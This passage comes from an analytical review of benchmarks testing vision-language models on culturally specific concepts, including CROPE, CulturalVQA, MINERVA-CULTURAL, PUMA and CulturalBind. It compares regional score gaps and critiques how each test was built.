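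Larger open models did better on *CROPE*, while POPE scores hardly changed with size. In a supplementary test, Llama-3.2 90B scored 86.3 on *CROPE*, slightly above its POPE score of 85.6. The 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both scored 77.8 on *CROPE*, and Molmo's scored 71.4. These three still scored 8 to 13 points lower than on POPE. A modest increase in size did not help LLaVA-1.5, which scored 61.6 on *CROPE* with 13 billion parameters and 62.3 with 7 billion.

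### How much of the drop comes from rarity

POPE and *CROPE* differ in more than the rarity of their concepts. Most importantly, the wrong names in *CROPE* are for things that look alike or serve the same purpose, while the absent objects in POPE are things that tend to occur together, such as a keyboard and a mouse, which don't look much alike. A model that confuses a thavil with another drum might also confuse a guitar with a lute, but POPE doesn't test such distinctions.

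POPE's results show how much the choice of wrong answers can affect scores. Its three versions use the same photographs and "yes" questions and differ only in how they choose the absent objects. InstructBLIP (2023) had an F1 of 89.3 when the absent objects were random and 78.5 when they were adversarial. The drop is smaller for newer models. Among those that Nikandrou and colleagues also tested, *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports drops of about 2 points for PaliGemma, 3 for LLaVA-OneVision and 6 for LLaVA-NeXT. None of the three versions deliberately uses lookalikes, which would probably lower the scores further. The results of Ghosh and colleagues also suggest this, since Molmo often confused similar-looking flowers, pets and dishes, most of which are not especially rare.

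The drop is also partly due to the mix of answers. About a third of *CROPE*'s correct answers are "yes", compared with half of POPE's, which lowers the F1 score of a model that says "yes" too often. If *CROPE* had been balanced and LLaVA-1.5 had still accepted correct and incorrect names at the rates it did, its F1 would have been about 66 or 67, so the imbalance accounts for roughly 4 of the 20 points it lost.

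Chairs and dogs are common, but models may also do well on POPE because they trained on similar photographs. POPE's photographs come from MSCOCO, and Li and colleagues note that developers built most of the instruction data for 2023 models from the same collection. This explanation would also apply to 2024 models if developers still built some of their instruction data from MSCOCO.

Errors in POPE's labels, by contrast, make the gap look too small. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck the photographs. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong, for example because the "motorcycle" was a scooter, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Errors were rarer among the "no" labels. With the error rates they found, a flawless model that answered "yes" to half of the ambiguous adversarial questions would score only about 89 on POPE, roughly the same as GPT-4o's 88.7. On the corrected labels, F1 averaged over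 POPE's three versions rose for 16 of 17 open models, and LLaVA-OneVision went from 87.9 to 92.8. GPT-4o might therefore have a gap of a few points that POPE is too noisy to reveal. *CROPE* has errors too, though its makers discarded disputed items.

The easy version of *CROPE*, which asks about things from a different category, could in principle help separate rarity from difficulty. If models did as well on it as on POPE, lookalikes would be the main cause of the drop. However, Nikandrou and colleagues built it to test whether long prompts confuse models, and they report how scores change when the prompt includes a definition, not the scores without one. Even high scores without a definition would not show that models recognise rare foods, because a model can reject "injera" for a picture of a drum without knowing what injera looks like.

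*CROPE* lacks a test on common concepts with equally close lookalikes, such as guitars with lutes and mandolins as the wrong answers, though the same selection procedure could produce one. It shows that small open models of 2024 often could not tell a rare instrument or dish from its lookalikes. Without such a test, it does not show how much better they would have done with familiar ones, so the 15-point average drop is a poor estimate of the effect of rarity. The items are difficult but not impossible, since GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 90B scored well on them.

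### Differences between source languages

Models did better on concepts from Swahili and Turkish than on those from Chinese, Indonesian and Tamil, even though there is far more Chinese text online than Swahili. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to the number of captioned pictures a vision-language model has trained on. That is true in general, but it does not explain why Swahili concepts would have more pictures.

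A more mundane possible explanation is how the concepts were selected. The researchers took the 40 least-covered concepts from each language's list, so a list with fewer rare concepts would yield an easier 40. The lists may also differ in the kinds of concepts they contain. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists eleven categories in *CROPE*, from food and clothing to religion. The hardest for most models were "Time", which includes celebrations, and "Speech and Language", which includes musical instruments such as the parai. Animals, plants and household objects were easier. Models would therefore tend to score well on a language whose list had many animals and few festivals.

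The names of the concepts also matter. All the questions are in English, and one of the Turkish concepts is called "paper marbling", so a model that has never encountered the Turkish art could still guess what to look for from the ordinary English words. The Chinese courtyard house is called "siheyuan", which contains no English words to guess from.

Chance could also account for some of the difference. With about 200 items per language, the difference between two languages' scores has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and allowing for items that share a concept makes it larger. Agreement between models does not remove this uncertainty, because they all answered the same items. In 2026, Nikandrou and colleagues tested a larger set of concepts and found that East Asia was among the regions where models scored higher, so the low Chinese scores in *CROPE* probably reflect its selection of items.

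### Adding a definition or a picture

Nikandrou and colleagues tested whether contextual knowledge makes up for what a model has not learned. They added the concept's Wikipedia summary, its Wikipedia picture with a caption, or both to the prompt. When the question was whether a plate of ugali was injera, for instance, the summary described injera as a sour, slightly spongy flatbread. Most of the summaries contain a similar description of appearance.

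All 14 open models did worse with the summary alone and answered "yes" more often. Llama-3.2's score fell from 79.1 to 53.2. PaliGemma's fell from 68.9 to 28.1, barely above the 26 it would get by always answering "yes". The scores may have fallen because a paragraph about injera makes a model more likely to answer that the picture shows injera, whatever is in it.

Eight of the models accept more than one picture and could take the other tests. These are their F1 scores:

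| Model (all 2024) | No context | Summary | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGen-MM | 69.2 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 74.1 | 64.7 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| VILA 8B | 74.9 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 49.5 | 72.4 |
| Mantis | 70.8 | 58.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70.7 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| Idefics2 | 70.6 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
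| Mean | 71.2 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 68.9 |

Five of the eight models did worse with any form of context than with none. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that context brought no notable improvement in any condition. This is true on average but not for XGen-MM, which gained 10 points from a single picture and matched Llama-3.2, the best of the smaller open models without context. InternLM-XComposer gained 7 points from the picture and summary together. Qwen2-VL gained 3 points, but rewording the prompt changes scores by about as much, so the gain may not mean much.

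Training might explain which models improved. XGen-MM, InternLM-XComposer and mPLUG-Owl3 had all trained on MMDU, a set of conversations about several pictures at once, built from Wikipedia. About a fifth of the concepts in *CROPE* also appear in MMDU, but the three models had no consistent advantage on those, so they had not simply memorised them. Training on Wikipedia text and pictures together could still have helped, although it was not enough for mPLUG-Owl3 to improve, and Qwen2-VL improved even though it was not in this group.

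The easy version helps explain why summaries did harm. When the wrong names came from a different category, most models improved with the summary or lost very little. They could evidently use a long prompt to reject a beverage when the picture showed an animal, but they could not use the details of a description to tell two similar things apart. The summary hurt PaliGemma, Llama-3.2 and Molmo about as much on the easy items as on the hard ones, so their problem seems to have been the length of the prompt itself.

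More pictures did not reliably help. The researchers gave one, two or three example pictures to the models that had done best with context, using only items with at least three Wikipedia pictures. The second picture raised the scores of mPLUG-Owl3 and Qwen2-VL and lowered the other models' scores. The third lowered every model's score except Qwen2-VL's.

These results cover the easiest case for retrieval, because the researchers supplied the right Wikipedia page and a retrieval system would also have to find it. However, the models are from 2024, and later models may not have the same trouble with long prompts and several pictures.

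### People given the same help

To test whether the context that the models failed to use was useful, Nikandrou and colleagues gave the same material to people who did not know the concepts. They recruited 36 English speakers for each of three conditions and asked each person ten questions, drawn from 100 items with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Participants rated their familiarity with each concept from 1 to 5, and the median rating was 1.

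| Help given | F1 | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 73.1 | 63% |
| Picture | 74.5 | 54% |
| Both | 80.9 | 58% |

People did best with both the summary and the picture. A regression on their individual answers estimated that the odds of a correct answer were about a third lower with either one alone. Both differences are narrowly statistically significant (adjusted *p* = 0.042). All three scores are well above the 50 or so expected from guessing, so the material contains enough information to answer most of the questions. Like the models, people said "yes" too often when they had only a summary.

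Nikandrou and colleagues contrast the people, who benefited from combining text and pictures, with the models, which did not, but the contrast is weaker than it appears. People did better with both than with a summary alone, and so did all eight models in the table above. Most of the models did worse with both than with neither, but the study has no human group that received neither. The researchers left it out because they did not want to set a human baseline for unaided recognition. Someone who has never heard of a noken would presumably do little better than guess without help, while the models started with an F1 of about 71, so their scores had more room to fall. A fairer comparison would use only the concepts that a given model cannot recognise unaided.

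Some models also scored closer to people than the contrast implies. With both kinds of help, XGen-MM scored 78.8 and Qwen2-VL scored 75.8, compared with 80.9 for people, although the people answered a smaller and more balanced set of questions. The human results still show that unfamiliarity alone does not explain LLaVA-OneVision's 59.8 or Idefics2's 54.3.

### Later models

Published *CROPE* scores seem to cover models only up to 2024. Nikandrou and colleagues expected later models to solve the test zero-shot, because benchmarks tend to saturate quickly and developers were taking more interest in representing many cultures. This was a reasonable expectation for questions in this form, since GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 90B had already come fairly close.

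Yes/no questions are a lenient test, however. In 2026, the same group reused *CROPE*'s concepts in a larger test where models had to name the pictured thing themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 44.6 and the open Gemma 3 27B scored 43.1. These scores are not comparable with F1 on *CROPE*, where guessing earns about half the marks, but they suggest that confirming a name is much easier for models than supplying it.

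A high *CROPE* score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because Nikandrou and colleagues have posted the test set online and a model released since could have trained on it.

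## Comparisons across countries and regions

*CROPE* compares rare concepts with common ones in five languages. Most other evidence for the gap comes from testing many models on pictures and questions from many countries and reporting a score for each country or region. These tests cover much more of the world, but each country has its own questions, and some countries' questions may be harder.

### The benchmarks of 2024

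*From Local Concepts to Universals* introduced GlobalRG, which includes a task in which models draw a box around a named object, such as a bayong. The task has 591 pictures, one per concept, from 15 countries. People from each culture chose the pictures and had to pick ones that showed other things besides the concept. Five open models, all from 2023, averaged 64.6% accuracy on North America, 47.0% on Latin America and 44.5% on Europe. The four general-purpose models among them scored 19% to 28% on South East Asia.

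"North America" consists of only 26 pictures, all from Canada, and "Europe" covers only Poland and Russia. With 26 pictures, one model's score has a standard error of about 9 points, so much of North America's lead may come from which 26 things the Canadian annotators picked. The Canadian pictures don't look easier than the rest. The target filled 12% of the picture on average, less than in most other countries, and an object detector counted more objects in the Canadian pictures than in those from most other countries.

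GlobalRG also has a search task with 3,000 pictures from 50 countries. A model is given a word for something found everywhere, such as "breakfast" or "funeral", and picks the pictures that match it best. The models returned pictures from many countries, but the breakfasts were mostly eggs, sausages and toast. No region came first for every word. The funerals were overwhelmingly European, while the pictures of people working fields returned by CoCa, a Google model from 2022, came from Africa and the Middle East.

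CulturalVQA, from *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, has 2,378 open-answer questions about 11 countries. Annotators wrote questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders would find hard, such as what Ethiopians call the pot they make coffee in (a jebena). GPT-4 marked the answers, and its marks matched human ones 73% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. These are the scores of the best closed model and the open model with the highest average, both from 2024:

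| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4 | 52.5 | 23.9 |
| Canada | 72.0 | 67.5 | 4.5 |
| India | 69.7 | 53.9 | 15.8 |
| USA | 66.8 | 71.4 | −4.6 |
| China | 65.2 | 53.0 | 12.2 |
| Germany | 61.5 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Turkey | 59.9 | 41.4 | 18.6 |
| Iran | 57.4 | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Ethiopia | 56.4 | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Rwanda | 46.4 | 28.7 | 17.7 |
| Nigeria | 43.3 | 33.9 | 9.4 |
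| Average | 61.4 | 46.2 | 15.2 |

The closed model, GPT-4o, had its largest lead over InternVL in Ethiopia (29.8 points), where InternVL did worst. GPT-4o did worst in Nigeria, where it led by only 9 points. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 94 Ethiopian questions, which would give the Ethiopian lead a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That lead is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

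GPT-4o and InternVL both averaged 69% on the United States and Canada, but on the three sub-Saharan countries GPT-4o averaged 49% and InternVL 30%. Testing only on North American material would have made it look as if InternVL, the best open model, had caught up with GPT-4o.

Contributors to CVQA, a multiple-choice test by Romero and colleagues, wrote each question in a local language and translated it into English by hand. GPT-4o, a closed model, scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in the local languages. LLaVA-1.5 (2023), the best open model tested, scored 49.6% and 35.5%. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o led by 26 points in English and 39 in the local languages, but LLaVA-1.5 is a small, older model that does not represent even the open models of mid-2024 well.

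LLaVA-1.5 scored 61% on the Brazilian questions and 40% on the Mongolian ones when both were asked in English. When the Mongolian questions were asked in Mongolian, its score fell to 28%, close to chance. Naming the country in the prompt made little difference to any of the open models' scores. Without the answer options, LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 49.6% to 30%, so some of its correct answers in the main test must have come from ruling out the alternatives.

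### Broader tests in 2025

Benchmarks then grew quickly in coverage. GIMMICK covers 144 countries, and ALM-bench, by Vayani and colleagues, covers 100 languages. *CultureVLM* introduces CultureVerse, a dataset of 19,682 concepts from 188 countries or regions, and also uses it for training.

Having people write questions for so many concepts would have cost too much, so GPT-4o extracted concepts from Wikipedia articles, discarded vague ones, and wrote a recognition, a knowledge and a scene question about each of the rest. Ten annotators checked the test set, which covers 11,085 of the better-known concepts with one picture each.

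The test covers 14 open models and two closed ones. Nearly all did best on the Americas, and all did worst on Africa or Asia, but the differences were modest. LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) ranged from 54% on Asia to 63% on the Americas, and GPT-4o (2024) from 89% on Africa to 91% on the Americas. On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o's scores had differed by 33 points between countries.

Several features of CultureVerse probably make the gap look small. Grouping results by continent averages out the differences between countries, and "the Americas" puts Bolivia with the United States. The dataset includes only concepts that appear at least twice in the Wikipedia documents about a country, which excludes the rarest. The scene questions are also easy, and some can be answered without the picture, such as one that asks what a theatrical character's face paint and elaborate costume might symbolise (the character's status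 and role). GPT-4o scored 96% on the scene questions and 85% on naming what the picture shows.

GPT-4o might have an advantage on questions it generated. The advantage is unlikely to be large, because Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), which did not generate them, scored 82% on the picture-naming task. Qwen2-VL 7B (2024), the best open model on that task, scored 76%.

Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, set a different task: naming the country where someone took a photograph. They used Country211, a collection with 100 photographs from each of 211 countries, sorted by GPS coordinates. The models included the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini and the open Gemma 3 27B and Aya Vision. Average accuracy depended heavily on the answer options:

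| Region | No options | Similar countries as options | Random countries as options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| North America | 41.9 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| All regions | 27.7 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

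When given no answer options, the models scored highest on South Asia, while their score on Western Europe was close to the average and slightly below that on North Africa. Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the models favour a few well-represented countries, such as India and the United States, rather than the West as a whole. The models also named the United States too often, which raises their accuracy on American photographs without any extra knowledge of the country.

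Identifying the country in a photograph is an imperfect test of whether a model knows a culture's concepts. A model could recognise every dish in a Central American meal and still be unable to tell Honduras from El Salvador, because people eat the same dishes in both. Central America's results fit this explanation. The region came last when models had no options to choose from, but scored well above Western Europe when the options were similar countries. Many of the photographs also show only a street or a landscape, with no culture-specific concept.

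### Long videos and Polish pictures in 2026

*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) uses videos instead of pictures. The benchmark has 2,400 open-answer questions about 540 videos, which average almost 13 minutes. It covers 18 locales, each a pair of a language and a country, such as Tamil in India. Local experts wrote the questions in the language of the video, and answering each one requires recognising something cultural and combining several pieces of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers.

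People from each locale scored 95%, although they could search the web. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), scored 45%, followed by GPT-5 (2025) at 42%. The better of two open models, Qwen3-VL (2025), scored 21.5%, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a closed model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on Korean videos (64%) and worst on Telugu (28%) and Tamil (32%).

Scores did not closely follow the amount of text online in each language. Russian has a great deal of it but came third from the bottom at 36%, while Indonesian came second from the top. Across India's five locales, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% on videos in English, about the same as on German or Japanese ones, but 42% in Hindi, 39% in Marathi and much less in Tamil and Telugu. The low Tamil and Telugu scores could therefore partly reflect difficulty with the languages rather than with what the videos show. However, the videos also differ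 between locales, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

In six locales, the researchers traced about 75% of the models' failures to errors of perception and found that gaps in knowledge were rare. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors in locating the right thing on screen occurred 67 times per 100 questions in Tamil and 25 times in British English. To identify the errors, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro break each expert's reasoning into pieces of evidence, find the first piece that the tested model had missed, classify the error and supply the missing piece as a hint. The tested model then tried again, which exposed any later errors.

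Singh, Nagrani and colleagues call these errors "cultural visual perception", but that label is too strong for many of them. In a large share, the model looked at the wrong moment in a long video, which models also do with videos unrelated to culture. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these errors from cultural ones. In addition, Gemini classified its own mistakes.

For current models, the best evidence here comes from a single country. Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *PUMA*, wrote 900 tasks in Polish, of which 300 ask about pictures of Polish history, contemporary life and geography. The remaining tasks cover sound and documents. Their results from August 2026 include more than 50 models. The table gives the average over the three picture categories, next to the score for transcribing difficult Polish documents. (For Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 3, one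 of the three category scores is worked out from the published averages.)

| Model | Weights | Polish culture in pictures | Transcribing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | closed | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | closed | 75 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | closed | 74 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | closed | 71 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | open | 57 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (2026) | open | 47 | 78 |
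| GPT-4o (2024) | closed | 43 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | open | 38 | 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | open | 21 | 5 |

Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, transcribes Polish documents about as well as GPT-5.5, the best closed model. On questions about Polish culture, it gets half as many right and scores 26 points lower. Weak image perception or poor Polish can't explain that gap. Gemma presumably lacks knowledge of Polish things and what they look like.

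Model size seems to matter a great deal for cultural knowledge. In the Qwen3.5 family, scores on the culture pictures rose from 9% with 9 billion parameters to 19% with 27 billion, 31% with 122 billion and 47% with 397 billion, while transcription scores rose only from 55% to 78%. Kimi K3, the best open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than most people who download a model could run.

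The absolute scores should be interpreted with care because *PUMA* uses strict marking. In one task, a model must name eight soups from their photographs in the right order, and one wrong soup makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-5.5 also refused 11 of the 300 picture questions, mostly ones about contemporary life, which lowered its score by up to 4 points. A manual check of four runs found that the marking rules had rejected correct answers on at most 1% of the questions.

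### Which regions and topics are hardest

North America ranks at or near the top in every test that includes it, and sub-Saharan Africa usually ranks near the bottom. The tests agree on little else. Even these rankings depend partly on loosely defined regions, since "North America" may mean Canada alone, and CultureVerse doesn't separate it from South America.

The results conflict most for Asia. East Asia was among the weaker regions for the general-purpose models on GlobalRG, with scores of 31% to 35%, but it ranked second on Country211, and Korean videos were the easiest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. South Asia ranked first on Country211, and India was InternVL's third-best country on CulturalVQA, but Telugu and Tamil ranked last on MINERVA-CULTURAL. The South Asian results are compatible if models often recognise that a picture is Indian but know much less about the festivals and crafts of Tamil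 Nadu or Telangana.

Models do not consistently score higher or lower on European countries than on others. GPT-4o scored lower on Germany than on Brazil, India or China. In GlobalRG, the specialised object detector Grounding DINO did well on Poland and the Philippines, although the general-purpose models struggled with South East Asia.

The benchmarks disagree about which topics are hardest, partly because they group topics differently. Food and pop culture were among the hardest subjects for LLaVA-1.5 on CVQA, where it scored 45% on food. Proprietary models on CulturalVQA also did worse on food and drink than on rituals and traditions. But on CultureVerse, most models did best on the group that contains food, plants, animals and natural scenery, and worst on history and landmarks. LLaVA-1.5 scored 56% on plants and animals in CVQA, so high scores on those subjects could be hiding lower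 scores on food in CultureVerse.

Pop culture may be harder for some developers' models than for others. On *PUMA*, Claude Fable 5 scored 62% on contemporary life, compared with 76% on history and culture and 85% on geography. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 82% and 85% on all three.

### Whether the gaps have shrunk

Finding out whether models have improved requires testing old and new models on the same questions. Scores from different tests can't show this, since the same model could get 90% on CultureVerse and 45% on *MINERVA-CULTURAL*.

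Open models have improved on Polish culture. The best of 2026, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B, both score higher than GPT-4o, the leading closed model of 2024, but not higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Among the 2025 models that Dadas and colleagues tested, the closed lead was about 47 points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 71% and the open GLM-4.6V at 25%. In 2026 the lead was 26 points. This suggests the gap has narrowed, but the 2025 models did not include Qwen3-VL, which might have scored higher than GLM-4.6V. Much of the narrowing also comes from very large models, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B still scores below GPT-4o.

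The regional difference is harder to judge. CultureVerse appears to show it shrinking as models improve:

| Model | Africa | Americas | Difference | Errors on Africa per error on the Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | 55.6 | 63.3 | 7.7 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2 11B (2024) | 74.6 | 80.9 | 6.4 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 84.9 | 89.6 | 4.7 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7 | 90.9 | 2.2 | 1.25 |

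The gap in percentage points shrinks mainly because scores near 100% leave less room for one. Models were still 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely to answer a question about Africa incorrectly, and this ratio was no lower for the better models than for LLaVA-1.5.

On CulturalVQA, the gap between North American and African countries was wider for the newer of two open models. LLaVA-1.5 (2023) averaged 55% on the United States and Canada and 22% on Ethiopia, Nigeria and Rwanda, while InternVL 1.5 (2024) averaged 69% and 30%. InternVL scored higher everywhere, but its gain was about twice as large in the North American countries as in the African ones, and only 2 points on Ethiopia.

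On *MINERVA-CULTURAL*, the average score rose from 13% for Qwen2.5-VL to 21.5% for Qwen3-VL, but both models had a gap of about 22 points between their best and worst locales. The closed models did not have a smaller gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23 points higher on British English than on Tamil and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher, compared with 21 for Qwen3-VL. The relative gap between these two locales did narrow across the Qwen models, as Qwen2.5-VL scored only a seventh as much on Tamil as on British English and Qwen3-VL scored two fifths as much.

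These three tests include no models from after 2025, and *PUMA* covers only Poland, a European country whose language has a substantial presence online. It is therefore unclear whether the large improvements of 2026 were as great for concepts from Ethiopia or Tamil Nadu as for Polish ones.

### Harder questions or weaker knowledge

Romero and colleagues caution that comparing countries on CVQA might not always be fair, because some countries' contributors mostly asked what a thing is, while others asked questions that need deeper knowledge. Brazil's high score on CulturalVQA may reflect the same problem, because the questions for Brazil often needed only a coarse identification of what was in the picture.

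The problem is easy to state formally. Suppose that model $m$'s score in region $r$ is

$$a_{m,r}=s_{m,r}-d_r$$

where $s_{m,r}$ is what the model knows about the region and $d_r$ is the difficulty of that region's questions. The difference between a model's scores in two regions contains both, and no number of extra models will separate them. But if two models $A$ and $B$ answer the same questions, the difficulty cancels:

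$$(a_{A,1}-a_{B,1})-(a_{A,2}-a_{B,2})=(s_{A,1}-s_{B,1})-(s_{A,2}-s_{B,2})$$

On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher than InternVL on the three African countries, and the two models tied on North America. InternVL's score therefore dropped about 19 points more than GPT-4o's between North America and the African countries. The African questions may have been harder, but if that lowered both models' scores equally, which is only roughly true, the extra drop reflects InternVL's weaker knowledge of those countries. The comparison doesn't show how much less GPT-4o itself knows about the African countries than about North America.

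Testing people on the same questions gives a rough measure of $d_r$. CulturalVQA compared each annotator's answers with those of others from the same country. Agreement was above 80% for Iran but only 62% for Nigeria and 56% for Rwanda, perhaps because customs differ within those two countries. Measuring GPT-4o's gap to people, rather than its raw score, changes the ranking of countries. GPT-4o scored 11 points lower on Rwanda than on Iran, but it was about 10 points behind people on Rwanda and more than 20 behind them on Iran. Across countries, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, so whatever made a country's questions difficult or contentious for its own people probably lowered GPT-4o's score too. For the open models, the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4.

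The regional gap remains after this correction, though its pattern changes. GPT-4o scored within 7 points of people on questions for the United States and Canada, but more than 13 points below them on questions for Ethiopia, India, Iran, Nigeria and Turkey. In two cruder checks, the number of reference answers per question had little relation to the scores, but question length was moderately related to the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini, which tended to do worse on countries with longer questions.

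*MINERVA-CULTURAL* has the most even human scores, from 91% to 98% across the 18 locales. People scored 95% on both the Tamil and the British questions, so the Tamil ones were not harder for people who know the culture and can look things up. They may still have been harder for models, because the researchers coached each local team to write questions that models would fail. A team that was especially good at this would lower the models' scores for its locale without affecting the human score.

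## Tests that separate knowing a concept from recognising it

Researchers ask a model about the same concept with and without a picture to find out whether it lacks a fact or fails to connect the fact with the picture. Regional scores like those in the previous section do not separate these causes. When a model wrongly answers a question about a pictured drum, a developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to add more text about the drum or more captioned pictures of it.

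### Describing a concept and naming it

Nikandrou and colleagues built CulturalBind (October 2026) mainly to test ways of correcting models after training, but they first measured what unmodified models knew. The benchmark has 3,216 pictures of 1,090 concepts from 14 regions. Some concepts come from *CROPE* and the rest from a large collection drawn from Wikidata. GPT-5.2 removed pictures that contained the concept's written name or that it judged atypical.

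The models had to describe each concept from its name alone and name it from a picture. They also answered factual questions in two versions, one that gives the concept's name and one that replaces it with a picture. These are the scores for the smallest and largest models of each open family and for GPT-5.2, all from 2025:

| Model | Description from name | Naming from picture | Facts, given the name | Facts, given the picture |
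|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 4B | 35.7 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 15.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.9 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |

Gemma 3 27B could describe 82.8% of the concepts but scored only 43.1 on naming them. The gap is partly due to more lenient marking of descriptions. The AI judge accepted a description with factual errors as long as it was clearly about the right concept. For naming, it gave full marks only for the specific term and half marks for a broader one, such as "daisy" for chamomile. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because they use the same questions and marking. There, Gemma 3 27B lost 18.5 points when a picture replaced the name, and GPT-5.2 lost 27.5.

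The picture itself could have distracted the models, so three of them were tested with the name and the picture together. Gemma 3 12B scored 43.1% with the name alone, 45.2% with both and 26.8% with only the picture. The two small Qwen3-VL models also did slightly better with both than with the name alone. Adding the picture therefore did not lower scores when the models were given the name.

Failed recognition is enough to explain the whole drop. If GPT-5.2 could answer factual questions only about concepts it recognised, and got its usual 67.7% of those right, then with a naming score of 44.6 it would get about 30% of the picture questions right. It actually got 40%, so it must have correctly answered some questions about things it could not name, perhaps by guessing the country from the surroundings. The same calculation underestimates the score of every model in the table. On average,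 then, CulturalBind shows little sign of the problem Venhoff and colleagues described, where a model recognises a thing but cannot recall facts about it.

Larger models improved much more on text than on pictures, as expected, since most of their extra parameters belong to the language model. Between 4 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL gained 21 points on description and less than 2 on naming. Between its smallest and largest versions, Gemma 3 gained 29 points on description and 11 on naming. The gap on factual questions therefore also grows with size, from 8.5 to 19 points for Qwen3-VL, because the larger model has learned more facts that it cannot retrieve from a picture, not because it is worse with pictures. However, 32 billion parameters is modest by 2026 standards, and on *PUMA*'s questions about Polish pictures, Qwen3.5 improved most between 27 and 397 billion.

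Food was the hardest kind of concept to recognise. The models averaged 24.6% on naming food and drink, compared with 41.4% on animals and plants and 46.6% on artefacts, while their text scores varied much less between these groups. They evidently know about as much about dishes as about tools but are much worse at recognising them by sight. Many stews look alike, though, and CulturalBind has no human scores to show how many a knowledgeable cook could name from one photograph.

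The choice of concepts also favours text scores over image scores, because every concept has an English Wikipedia page. For a dish without a page, a model may lack both the facts and the link between the dish's name and its picture. The gap between its text and image scores would then be smaller, even though the model has less information about the dish.

### The weak correlation

Nikandrou and colleagues found that a model's ability to describe a concept was only weakly correlated with its ability to recognise it. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.37 across the models and was weakest for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0 on naming the concepts it could describe and 18.8 on naming the others. Both figures are below its overall score of 44.6, so the researchers must have averaged them differently, perhaps over concepts rather than pictures. They conclude that textual and visual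 knowledge are largely decoupled, and are no more closely linked in larger models.

The correlation is a poor guide to this, because it depends on how many concepts a model can describe. For an ability scored as yes or no and another scored in degrees, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{m_1-m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average naming scores for concepts the model can and cannot describe, $s$ is the standard deviation of all its naming scores, and $p$ is the share of concepts it can describe. When $p$ is close to 1, the square root is small, and so is $r$.

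GPT-5.2 can describe 90.5% of the concepts, which makes the square root 0.29. Qwen3-VL 8B can describe 67.7%, which makes it 0.47. The difference $m_1-m_0$ is nearly the same for both models, at 22 points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Qwen3-VL 8B, but their correlations are 0.18 and 0.29, respectively. Even if GPT-5.2 never recognised a concept that it could not describe, its correlation would reach only about 0.3. The low correlations for the strongest models are therefore not evidence that the two abilities become less related as models improve.

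The naming scores themselves are more informative. Every model scored between 1.7 and 2.7 times as high on concepts it could describe as on the others, so the abilities are related. But no model scored above 43 even on the concepts it could describe. Knowing a concept from text helps with recognising it and is far from enough.

### Two objections to the comparison

Describing a nadaswaram starts from the word, whereas naming one requires producing it, so the two tasks differ in direction as well as in medium. People also find naming harder. Someone who can explain what an astrolabe is may not recall the word when shown one. Some of the models' failures could likewise come from difficulty retrieving a rare name, regardless of what the prompt contains.

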